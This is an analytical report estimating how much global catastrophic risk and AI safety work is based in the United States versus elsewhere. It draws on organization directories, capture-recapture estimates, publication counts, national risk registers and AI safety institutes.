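Concordia AI's updated list had 11 key groups, two fewer than the first edition in October 2023. Concordia had removed five for too few relevant publications, merged two at Tsinghua University that had the same leader, and added four. The list became shorter because Concordia had adopted what it called "a much higher bar for inclusion". Over the same period, Chinese research on frontier AI safety grew from an average of six papers a month in the earlier seven months to nearly 15 in the following six, so comparing only the two totals would wrongly suggest that the field was shrinking.

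By 2026 the list was much longer. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition on 14 July, which identifies 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly one in ten. The number of groups probably did grow, given the growth in papers, but a change in the rule for listing groups could account for part of the rise, as one did for the earlier fall.

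McAleese's one Chinese group is 9% of Concordia's 2024 total and 4% of its 2026 total of 28. The 2024 comparison is probably fairer to him, because he compiled his list in September 2025 and some of the 28 groups may have qualified only after that. By either count, he missed most of the Chinese groups that a local compiler considered important. He did better on policy and governance, where he listed four Chinese organizations, including Concordia.

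Adding only the missing Chinese groups to McAleese's list would overcorrect it. With 27 more Chinese entries, the minimum American share of the technical list would fall from 59% to 43% (41 of 96). But Concordia's rule would also add American groups if applied to the United States, where many university researchers have probably supervised three papers on AI safety without appearing on any list of organizations. The Berkeley researcher who pointed out the Chinese gap also mentioned American programs that use the label "responsible AI". He added that his own center had about 18 full-time technical researchers, while McAleese had put the figure at ten.

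Large American policy groups can also go unnoticed. The MATS contractor had never heard of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington organization with 34 employees and an annual budget of probably more than $20 million. McAleese's list also omits the organization.

Even a careful national list leaves questions about what counts as Chinese. One of the groups on Concordia AI's 2024 list was a ByteDance team whose relevant researchers were in the United States. Another was at Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. The length of a list also depends on which topics it covers. The usual Chinese term for AI safety also covers AI security, such as protecting models from attack or theft. Concordia AI excluded most security research, as well as work on military AI and smaller models. A compiler who included everything the Chinese term covers would produce a much longer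 list.

### Correcting for uneven coverage

A list's coverage rate is the fraction of eligible organizations that it includes. A list that missed most organizations would still give the correct American share if its coverage rate were the same in every country.

Suppose there are A eligible organizations in the United States and F in the rest of the world. A list contains a fraction *c*<sub>A</sub> of the American ones and *c*<sub>F</sub> of the foreign ones. It will therefore have *c*<sub>A</sub> × A American entries and *c*<sub>F</sub> × F foreign entries. Dividing the first by the second gives the listed odds, the number of American entries for each foreign one:

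listed odds = (A ÷ F) × (*c*<sub>A</sub> ÷ *c*<sub>F</sub>)

A ÷ F is the true odds. Rearranging gives the correction:

**true odds = listed odds × (coverage abroad ÷ coverage in the United States)**

The American share equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. Listed odds of 3.2 give a share of 3.2 ÷ 4.2, or 76%, which is close to the 75% in GCRI's directory. If the list covers 80% of organizations in the United States and 30% of those abroad, the true odds are 3.2 × 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 1.2, and the true share is 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 55%.

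The table gives the result for other assumptions about foreign coverage. The listed odds are 3.2 and American coverage is 80% throughout.

| Coverage abroad | True odds | True American share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 | 76% |
| 60% | 2.4 | 71% |
| 40% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 30% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 44% |
| 8% | 0.32 | 24% |

The estimated American share depends only on the ratio between the two coverage rates, so coverage of 15% abroad and 40% in the United States would also give 55%. The United States loses its majority only if an eligible American organization is more than about 3.2 times as likely to be on the list as an eligible foreign one.

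The actual numbers in GCRI's 2013 directory give a similar answer. It has 97 American entries and 33 others, so the odds that an entry is American are 2.9 to 1. If the directory covered 80% of American organizations and 30% of the others, the true American share would be 52%. Leaving out the eight entries without a clear host country raises the odds to 3.9 to 1 and the corrected share to 59%.

These coverage rates are assumptions. In 2013, GCRI listed only one of the six regional disease surveillance networks whose leaders founded CORDS (17%), which is some evidence that its foreign coverage was low. But this group is very small, and most of its members come from poorer regions. Coverage of British think tanks was probably higher. The foreign rate in the formula is an average over all foreign countries, weighted by the number of eligible organizations in each.

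The formula also works for a pair of countries. McAleese's technical list has at least 41 American groups and one Chinese group, so the listed odds are 41 to 1. If he found half of the eligible American groups, there would be 82. The true odds would then be about 7.5 to 1 with Concordia's 2024 total of 11 Chinese groups, and about 2.9 to 1 with its 2026 total of 28. The American lead remains in both cases, but it is much smaller than on the list. Both odds depend on the assumed American coverage, and would double if McAleese found only a quarter of the American groups.

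Coverage has a definite value only if the inclusion rule is clear enough for two people to apply it the same way. Concordia's rule is clear enough, but GCRI's required only some work on GCR, and nobody can say how many of the world's ministries, hospitals and universities meet it. For a list like that, the corrected American share depends as much on how the rule is interpreted as on how many organizations are missing.

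### Estimating coverage from two lists

Without a reliable national list to check against, compilers can estimate coverage with capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Later the biologist catches a second batch and counts how many are marked. If a third are, the first batch was probably about a third of all the fish in the lake.

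For organizations, two lists take the place of the two catches. If list A has n<sub>1</sub> entries, list B has n<sub>2</sub>, and m organizations are on both, then list A contains a fraction m ÷ n<sub>2</sub> of the organizations on list B. If list B is a fair sample, list A should contain about the same fraction of all N organizations:

m ÷ n<sub>2</sub> = n<sub>1</sub> ÷ N, and therefore **N = n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> ÷ m**

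The fraction m ÷ n<sub>2</sub> also estimates list A's coverage rate, which the correction formula requires. The next table uses invented numbers to show how the two methods work together.

| Invented example | American | Foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Entries on list A (n<sub>1</sub>) | 192 | 60 |
| Entries on list B (n<sub>2</sub>) | 100 | 40 |
| On both lists (m) | 80 | 12 |
| Estimated coverage of list A (m ÷ n<sub>2</sub>) | 80% | 30% |
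| Estimated total (N) | 240 | 200 |

List A is 76% American. The estimated totals are 240 American and 200 foreign organizations, so the estimated true American share is 240 ÷ 440, or 55%, the same result as before. The two lists together contain only 88 different foreign organizations, so merging them would still leave out 112 of the estimated 200.

The method assumes that being on one list does not make an organization more likely to be on the other. Compilers often break this assumption by copying. Suppose the compiler of list B in the invented example also copies 20 American and 20 foreign entries from list A. The foreign entries on list B increase from 40 to 60, and the foreign overlap increases from 12 to 32. The estimated foreign total drops from 200 to about 113, although the actual number of organizations is unchanged.

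The same copying lowers the American estimate only slightly, from 240 to about 230, because List A already contained most of the American organizations and a large overlap was likely anyway. The estimated American share rises from 55% to 67%. Copying generally makes N too low, and in this example it also hides much of the gap in foreign coverage.

Compilers in this field often copy from other lists. GCRI built its directory from earlier lists, and McAleese used data from MATS, so a comparison between his list and the MATS census would probably show too much overlap. Lists can also overlap too much without copying if their compilers all search in English and hear about the same well-known organizations. A small group that publishes only in Japanese or Portuguese is likely to be missing from both lists, so comparing them would not reveal it.

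Other errors make the estimate too high. An organization that changes its name between two lists may be counted as two, which makes the overlap too small. The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk, for example, became the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A compiler who deliberately looks for organizations that earlier lists left out will also reduce the overlap. So will foundings and closures between the two lists, because the organizations affected existed when only one of the lists was compiled.

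The 2014 list and Sundaram and Mani's appendix allow a rough trial with real data. The 2014 list has 12 American entries and six others, counting the two for the World Economic Forum as one. The appendix has 25 American entries and 26 others. Four American organizations are on both lists: the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, GCRI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. So are three others: the Oxford and Cambridge institutes and the World Economic Forum.

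This gives an estimate of 12 × 25 ÷ 4 = 75 American organizations and 6 × 26 ÷ 3 = 52 others, for an American share of 59%. But one more foreign match would raise the share to 66%, and one fewer would lower it to 49%. The seven matches are among the best-known organizations in the field, so fame may have helped them get onto both lists. The real totals are probably higher, especially outside the United States.

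Replacing the 2014 list with the World Academy's leaves only one American match and two non-American ones. The estimated totals then rise to 225 American organizations and about 180 elsewhere, mostly because the lists being compared have different inclusion rules. An insurance company that publishes risk surveys had little chance of appearing in an appendix of research institutes, so the small overlap is almost no evidence of how many organizations either compiler missed.

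A better estimate would need two lists with the same inclusion rule and date but different ways of finding organizations. For example, one compiler could search the web in English while people in each country searched local charity registers, university websites and research grants. Concordia has done the second kind of search for AI safety in China. Comparable lists for other hazards and countries would let researchers replace the assumed coverage rates with measured ones.

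## Where research on global catastrophic risk is published

Publication databases can also show where work on GCR is done. Authors state where they work, so a paper can count toward a country even if no directory compiler has heard of the author's organization. In two counts of the field's literature, American and British authors account for about 60% and 65% of the publications. Those shares are lower than the 79% of entries in GCRI's 2013 directory that are American or British (103 of 130). But both counts began with searches for English phrases, so they probably miss much of the same foreign work that the directories miss. In separate data on AI safety, most of the recent conference papers have no known link to the organizations and funders that specialists track.

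### The OpenAlex count

Jehn and colleagues were the first to systematically analyze the field's literature. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalog of scholarly publications, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". The search covered titles, abstracts and, where OpenAlex had it, the full text, and returned 3,437 documents.

Many of these were irrelevant, because "existential risk" can also mean a threat to a single patient or industry. Jehn and colleagues narrowed the results in three steps:

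1. They linked documents that cite the same references, a method called bibliographic coupling. A shared reference counted for less if many other documents in the collection also cited it.
2. They grouped the linked documents into clusters with standard software. They discarded documents with no links to the main group, documents with very weak links, and clusters of five or fewer.
3. The nine authors read titles and abstracts and removed eight clusters that most of them considered irrelevant. They later removed three small clusters that contained hardly any relevant documents.

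This left 1,105 documents, about a third of the original results, in ten clusters on subjects such as artificial intelligence, climate change, pandemics and food security. Yearly output grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

Authors in the United States and Britain together contribute around 60% of publications on global catastrophic risk, so the American share alone is lower. Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute substantially, but few authors work outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

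One referee of the article by Jehn and colleagues observed that another team would be unlikely to get exactly the same results, because the selection relies so much on the authors' judgment. This probably affects the country shares less than the clusters.

The second step may matter more for geography. About half of the original documents had no links to the main group, either because they cited different literature or because their reference lists in OpenAlex were faulty or missing. Jehn and colleagues checked these documents by hand and found relevant work among them, including an anthology edited at Cambridge. A paper written for readers in India or Brazil that cites mostly local sources could easily fail the same test, even if it were in English. The rule was meant to remove irrelevant papers, but it may also have removed some of the work least connected to the British and American literature.

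A few prolific authors also strongly affect the totals. In two of the ten clusters, a small group wrote most of the documents. Seth Baum of GCRI and David Denkenberger of ALLFED have published the most overall, so ALLFED's Colorado address could noticeably raise the American share.

### The Scopus count

Sundaram and Mani made a simpler count, which they call a "crude analysis" of English-language academic literature. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, two commercial databases, for the same two phrases in publications up to 2024.

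| Database | "Existential risk" | "Global catastrophic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Scopus | 455 documents | 131 documents |
| Web of Science | 244 documents | 76 documents |

They used the larger Scopus results to compare regions:

| Authors' location | Share of publications |
|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 64.8% |
| Other European countries | 38.8% |
| South and Southeast Asia | 3.6% |
| South America | 3.4% |
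| Africa | 1.1% |

Africa's 1.1% share represents at most about six papers, because the two Scopus searches returned 586 documents in total, counting any duplicates twice. One active research group could double that share in a year or two.

The American and British share is close to the 60% from OpenAlex, but this only weakly confirms that figure, because both teams searched for the same English phrases and Sundaram belonged to both. Sundaram and Mani also don't describe removing irrelevant results, although they warn that the phrases often appear in unrelated publications. They conclude that English-speaking countries produce most of the research, but a search of English-language literature cannot really test that.

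### Papers with authors in several countries

The Scopus shares add up to 111.7%, even though the table leaves out Canada, Australia, China and Japan. This is probably because of whole counting, which credits a full paper to every country with at least one author. *Disaster Informatics after the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2025), a study of disaster research, uses this method, counting a country once per document however many of the authors work there.

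The alternative is fractional counting, which divides the credit for each paper among its authors' countries. Suppose a paper has two American authors, one British author and one German author, with the British author listed first. The table shows how much credit each country would get.

| Rule | United States | Britain | Germany | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional, equal parts per country | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
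| Fractional, by number of authors | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| First author only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A country's share under whole counting is the proportion of papers with at least one author there. It is a good measure of how often a country takes part, but adding different countries' shares together counts some papers twice.

Sundaram and Mani may have calculated the 64.8% for the United States and Britain by adding the two national totals. If so, papers with both American and British authors count twice, and less than 64.8% of papers have an author from either country. The two countries would then have at most 58% of all the credits (64.8 ÷ 111.7), and less once the missing countries are included.

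The article by Jehn and colleagues illustrates how fractional counting works. Its nine authors give addresses in the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Luke Kemp lists both Cambridge and the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. Splitting his share between them gives the United States 3.5 ninths of the paper, or 39%. Counting only his first address, as in the disaster study, lowers the American share to 33%. Two of the three other American addresses are ALLFED's.

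The choice of counting rule often makes less difference across a whole field. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on bias in AI, found American authors on 389 papers and American first authors on 337, or 13% fewer. For papers on health and clinical AI, the American share was 45.7% when all authors were counted and 45.2% when only first authors were. So the counting rule is unlikely to explain a large national lead, though it can change the size of a small one.

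### Work that the searches miss

Both searches required an exact English phrase, so they would find articles in Chinese, Spanish or French only if an English title or abstract used one of the two phrases. A translator might well write "global catastrophe risk" or "threat to human survival" instead.

Jehn and colleagues give several examples of relevant work their search missed. Researchers at the University of Helsinki study shocks to the world's food supply large enough to qualify as GCR, but do not use the term. The search also missed much of the research on nuclear war, which has no cluster of its own, and most work on asteroids and ecological collapse. These fields were already well established when Bostrom and others introduced the terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk".

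The two counts miss American work too. Two of the missing studies, on the climate after a nuclear war and on the resulting famine, came from teams led at Rutgers University in New Jersey. Even one of ALLFED's own papers, on growing seaweed as food after a nuclear war, is missing because it does not mention GCR. The counts are best understood as measuring the community that uses this vocabulary, which grew up around a few British and American institutes.

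These counts also omit reports and online writing. Researchers publish much of the technical work on advanced AI on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, and Sundaram and Mani also mention informal Google Documents. Including online writing would probably raise the American and British share, since the main forums are in English and many of their contributors work in those two countries. Including government reports and think-tank studies published in other languages would lower it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

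Publications without a digital object identifier (DOI), the standard permanent code for an online publication, are also easy to miss. Jehn and colleagues found that OpenAlex did not pick up blogs and newspaper articles for this reason. Formal publications can be missed too, because access to DOI registration is unequal. According to OPENBIB's *Coverage and Quality of OpenAlex Funding Data*, relying on DOIs can exclude publications from developing countries.

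The correction formula for lists of organizations also works for papers. If American and British papers make up 60% of those found, they outnumber the rest by 1.5 to 1. If the search is only half as likely to find an eligible paper from elsewhere, the true ratio is 0.75 to 1, and the true share is about 43%. The true share falls below 50% if American and British papers are more than 1.5 times as likely to be found, which is a fairly small difference for a search that uses only English phrases. Testing the assumption that papers from elsewhere are half as likely to be found would require equivalent searches in other languages.

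Publication records also cannot be converted directly into a count of organizations, because OpenAlex mainly records universities and does not identify the institutes within them. A paper from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, for example, appears under the University of Cambridge. Jehn and colleagues say that many of the most prolific authors work at ALLFED, GCRI and the Cambridge and Oxford institutes, but their breakdown by institution lists none of these four by name. The same limitation would make it hard to find a small research group that the directories had overlooked at a university in Japan or Mexico.

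The OpenAlex and Scopus counts rely on English, as the directories mostly do, so they are not an independent check on the directories or a suitable second source for capture-recapture.

### AI safety papers from outside the known organizations

Around a quarter of the publications that Jehn and colleagues analyzed each year are about AI, so the geography of AI research has a large effect on the whole field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 study, used a language model to classify papers from their titles and abstracts, which avoids the problem of exact phrases. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026, except NeurIPS 2026. The model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers. The proportion rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

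The researchers then looked for the organizations behind these papers by comparing each paper's first page and acknowledgments with a prepared list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. They used a language model to check the matches. About 600 of the 2,328 papers, roughly a quarter, were linked to a name on the list.

| Year | Safety papers checked | Linked to a listed organization or funder | Share |
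|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 2026 | 954 | 150 | 16% |

The listed organizations and funders are linked to far more papers than before, but most of the growth came from researchers without such links, who published four papers in 2019 and 804 in 2026. A list of well-known AI safety organizations would therefore leave out the producers of most recent conference papers on the subject, even if it included every organization tracked in the study.

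Missed matches explain only a little of this. The researchers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 share from 16% to about 17%. The prepared list is a more serious limitation, because if its compilers did not know about a Chinese or Korean safety group, that group's papers would count as coming from outside the field's organizations.

The classification is also broad. It includes work on interpretability (understanding how a model produces its outputs) and on making models resist misleading inputs, and the researchers did not score papers by their relevance to existential risk. A university laboratory that publishes one such paper would not normally qualify as a GCR organization. The conferences include little of the policy work that think tanks do. Only 26 of the 2,328 papers are about policy and governance, and only three are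 about biological risks.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* groups papers by organization and funder, not by country. Judging by the leading organizations, the work is fairly international. When each paper is assigned to the organization that led it, the top three are MATS (48 papers), headquartered in the United States; Mila (46), in Canada; and Google DeepMind (42), in Britain but owned by an American company. The attribution rules favored Mila, and credited training programs like MATS even when they were only thanked in a paper.

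Counting every affiliation changes the order. Google DeepMind then comes first with 107 papers, followed by two American companies, OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Staff at these companies often contribute to papers that other institutions lead.

Funding is more concentrated. Authors credit Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, compared with ten for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute. These credits identify some of the funders but not where the research took place, so counting papers by funder would credit the United States for a study that Open Philanthropy paid for in Britain or Canada.

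Two other projects provide country figures for AI research. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a model to identify AI safety articles, using a very broad definition, and found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* and its earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, report the authors' countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers "responsible AI" papers at six conferences, including the three above. This category includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety.

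| Count | American authors | Chinese authors | European authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 19% |
| ETO, 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 18% |
| ETO, 2018–2023, most-cited 10% | 44% | 18% | 17% |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 | 62% | 25% | Not given |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | 26% | 53% | Not given |

The Stanford HAI percentages are each country's papers divided by the total for the year. The ten leading places in 2025 have 1,811 papers between them, more than the year's total of 1,521, so Stanford HAI evidently counts some papers under more than one country.

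Some of the changes in the table are too large to take at face value. The two ETO editions share five of their six years, so the fall from 40% to 30% probably reflects a change in the data or the model more than a change in who does the research. In the Stanford HAI figures, American papers fell by exactly half, from 788 to 394, and Chinese papers rose from 322 to 812, while the total grew by 19%. Stanford HAI considers the reversal consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally, but a change in how it assigned papers to countries could also have contributed. The United States still has the most papers over 2019–2025 as a whole.

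ETO includes only articles with English titles and abstracts, and leaves out those published solely in Chinese. Some articles also lack information about where their authors work. The Chinese share of AI safety research is therefore probably higher than 12%.

Even so, the latest ETO figure for American authors is about half the American share of McAleese's technical organizations, which is at least 59%. The two figures measure different things, and ETO's broad definition covers many researchers who would not think of themselves as working on catastrophic risk. These differences may not explain the whole gap. American researchers are more likely to work in an organization with "AI safety" in its name or mission, while researchers elsewhere may do similar work in ordinary university departments that the lists leave out.

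## Government bodies and the countries that have them

Directories and literature searches depend on someone finding an organization or a paper, but government bodies are easier to trace. A legislature usually passes a law to create one, a finance ministry pays for it, and treaty organizations publish lists of their members. These records exist for a public health agency in Senegal even if a compiler in New York has never heard of it.

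Judging by such records, governments on every inhabited continent work on hazards that could cause a global catastrophe. Far fewer treat global catastrophe as a separate subject. Of the four countries compared below, only the United States has produced a national risk assessment focused on it.

Official records also have gaps, partly because some of the work is secret. Britain leaves certain highly sensitive areas out of its public list of risks, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), and New Zealand keeps the detailed profiles behind its list confidential. Many governments also spread the work over several ministries, so someone compiling a list may find no single body responsible for it.

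A legal duty also does not prove that anyone is carrying it out. The International Health Regulations, which set out how countries must prepare for and report outbreaks, are legally binding. But Sundaram and Mani cite a review that found many countries applied them only in part, knew too little about them or deliberately ignored them.

### The American law and the RAND assessment

Before 2022, American agencies dealt with each catastrophic threat separately. According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2022), nobody had ever made a coordinated assessment of the global catastrophic risks facing the country. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill to change this. It would have established a committee drawn from several agencies, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254*.

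The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022, has no such committee. Congress gave the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) instead. The U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk without a number, as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The two officials have three main tasks:

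- **Assessment:** they must report to Congress every ten years, with expert estimates of the likelihood and consequences of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years.
- **Strategy:** they must plan how to meet the basic needs of American civilians after a catastrophe. The plan has to assume that state and local governments are largely out of action and that the military is unable to help much.
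- **Exercise:** FEMA must test the strategy within a year of its completion.

They must coordinate with senior staff from 16 other departments and offices, including NASA, the Treasury and the now-defunct USAID. Congress created no new agency and gave the Secretary new authority only to coordinate the assessments and reports. The most explicit American law on global catastrophic risk therefore doesn't change a count of government agencies.

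The assessment came from RAND, a think tank that runs a research center for the Department of Homeland Security. The department and FEMA requested the work. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It concludes that the overall risk has grown in recent years and will probably keep growing over the next decade, though the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes should stay the same or fall.

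Congress had asked for 30-year estimates, but Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities. They could give frequencies for natural hazards, such as one very large volcanic eruption about every 15,000 years. They reported that published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. They found little evidence for estimating the likelihood of an AI catastrophe.

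The next report is due by December 2033. It is uncertain whether FEMA will have the staff to do much more than that. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put FEMA's disaster workforce on its list of high-risk problems in February 2025. More employees left through voluntary departure programs over the following year.

### National risk registers

A national risk register is a government's list of emergencies that could seriously harm the country, usually with an estimate of how likely and how damaging each one is. Registers are much more common than laws on global catastrophic risk, and those of Britain, Switzerland and New Zealand come close to covering the subject but do not fully cover it.

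The UK government published the latest edition of its register of risks, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. It lists 95 risks. One of the most serious is a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, which officials give a 5–25% chance of happening within five years and say could make half the population ill. For every risk, they describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. This is a sensible way to plan for emergencies, but it excludes most existential risks from the start.

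The UK risk register also uses "catastrophic" for much smaller events. An earlier edition applied the word to any event with more than 1,000 deaths, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security*. The 2008 threshold for a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths, is ten thousand times higher.

The British government considers at least one existential risk outside its national risk register, so someone compiling a list who checked only that register would miss it. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that it assesses separately from sudden emergencies. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the science and technology department's own AI risk register already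 included them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Switzerland's list of 44 hazards includes a meteor and a volcanic eruption, but the scenarios in the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026) are much smaller than global catastrophes. The meteor explodes over a populated area and sends a shock wave across 150 by 200 kilometers. The eruption happens abroad and disrupts European air traffic for several days. The office selects hazards that could occur in Switzerland and have already caused serious damage there or elsewhere, so a nuclear winter or an AI takeover would not qualify, and the list does not include AI in any form.

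New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists 28 risks in *New Zealand's National Risk Register*, and included the register as an annex to its briefing *Building New Zealand's Long-term Resilience to Hazards* (2025). In *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, the New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson (2025) criticized the draft briefing for concentrating on familiar local hazards and leaving out nuclear war, large eruptions abroad and bioengineered pandemics. They think the main danger to New Zealand from a distant nuclear war is a long breakdown in trade, which would cut off fuel for farm machinery, and a colder climate, which would reduce harvests.

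| Country | Latest assessment | Risks | What the scenarios describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | RAND assessment, 2024 | 6 | Global catastrophe and human extinction |
| Britain | National Risk Register, 2026 | 95 | National emergencies, excluding unlikely extremes |
| Switzerland | National risk analysis, 2025 edition | 44 | Major national emergencies |
| New Zealand | National Risk Register | 28 | Hazards and threats of national significance |

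Boyd and Wilson cite both Britain and the United States as examples of countries that take extreme risks more seriously. That seems generous to the British register, given what its worst-case rule excludes. It also fits poorly with their earlier paper, *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, which found that national risk assessments leave out almost all the largest risks.

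The period that an assessment covers explains some of these omissions. British officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years, and their lowest likelihood category is anything below 0.2%. RAND's figure for very large eruptions works out to about 0.03% over five years. Over the 30 years in the American law, the chance rises to about 0.2%, which is still small but harder to dismiss for an event that could cause famine on several continents.

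### Agencies for single hazards

Most governments deal with each of these hazards separately, and the work is spread much more widely for some hazards than for others.

Pandemic agencies are the most widespread type of government body in this field. Most countries have a counterpart to the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Africa also has a continental one, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC). It opened in 2017, is based in Addis Ababa, and serves the 55 members of the African Union. In August 2024 it declared an mpox outbreak a continental emergency, a day before the World Health Organization declared an international one.

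Africa CDC does not present itself as a GCR organization, so it does not contradict Sundaram and Mani's statement that Africa has none. But it shows that their statement is a poor guide to who would respond to a pandemic there. Britain's equivalent is the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), whose latest five-year review of health threats is the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026).

Asteroid defense is far more concentrated, because few countries can search the sky systematically or launch a spacecraft. NASA has had a Planetary Defense Coordination Office since 2016, and in 2022 it crashed a probe into a small asteroid to change its orbit. The European Space Agency runs a coordination center for near-Earth objects in Frascati, Italy, and in 2024 it launched a mission to examine the asteroid that NASA hit.

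Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, place a United Nations committee on outer space at the center of asteroid defense, but experts in national space agencies and research institutes do most of the work. A country can join the group that plans asteroid missions only if it can contribute to one. Rhodes and Kemp consider NASA's funding particularly important and worry about what would happen if a major partner withdrew. The American lead is probably real here, since a compiler is unlikely to have overlooked another country's asteroid-deflection program.

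Nuclear agencies are harder to compare because they do such different things. The American National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the country's warheads and works to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil, which have no nuclear weapons, have run a joint inspection agency in Rio de Janeiro since 1991. Its inspectors check that both countries use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. GCRI's 2013 directory left this agency out.

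### Treaties and international bodies

In a study that first appeared in 2019, Rhodes and Kemp mapped the international rules for each hazard. They found treaties on several hazards, including climate change and nuclear weapons, but these usually lacked clear means of enforcement. No central body has the power to coordinate responses to global catastrophes or to look out for new ones.

The resources of these international bodies bear little relation to the size of the danger. When Rhodes and Kemp did their study, the organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had around 500 staff and a yearly budget of about €70 million. Biological weapons could plausibly kill far more people, but the convention that bans them had a support unit of three people and no inspections.

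International discussion of existential risks is similarly uneven. Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the United Nations' digital library for mentions of these risks and found 97, of which 67 were about nuclear war.

Membership is a better measure than headquarters of how many countries take part in these bodies. But a government can easily join a treaty and then do almost nothing, so membership lists overstate how widely the work is shared, while directories understate it.

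### AI safety institutes

Governments started creating AI safety institutes in late 2023, when Britain and the United States announced theirs. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes them as government-backed organizations responsible for reducing risks from AI. Some concentrate on present problems such as privacy and bias, while others focus on catastrophic risks such as attacks on critical infrastructure or a loss of control over advanced systems. A list limited strictly to global catastrophic risk would include only the second group.

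The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The members met in San Diego a year later and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's new role as coordinator on 9 December 2025.

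The new name reflects a narrower focus on how to test AI systems well. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out the points agreed in San Diego. For example, participants agreed that evaluators should define in advance what a test is for and publish enough detail for others to repeat it. As coordinator, Britain promised to turn these points into detailed guidance during 2026.

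The members completed their first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The institutes in Singapore, Canada and France each wrote an accompanying article, so the work extends beyond the two countries that started it.

Several bodies have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anyone who now searches for "AI safety institute" could miss the network and both original institutes.

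Only one of the network's ten members is American, a much smaller share than on any of the lists of organizations. But each member has one place however much it spends, so the 10% American share is less informative than which countries are included. The network represents 35 countries, counting every country in the European Union. Kenya is the only one in Africa, and none is in Latin America. A country could also join before it had an institute. Australia joined in 2024 but did not announce its own until November 2025.

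Early budgets suggest that Britain invested the most. The British government gave £100 million in 2023 to the task force that became its institute. Canada committed C$50 million over five years, and Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in fiscal year 2024. These sums cover different periods and are probably out of date, but the British figure is so much larger that differences in accounting probably don't explain Britain's lead. Staff figures are less complete. South Korea planned for about 30 people, and McAleese estimated 50 for the European AI Office.

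### China and India

China and India have bodies outside the network. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris, calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

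Singer and colleagues concluded that the association exists mainly to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to test AI models itself, although several of its members did. Its leaders have credibly said that the government supports it, but the exact relationship is unclear. It focuses more on catastrophic risk than many newer institutes do.

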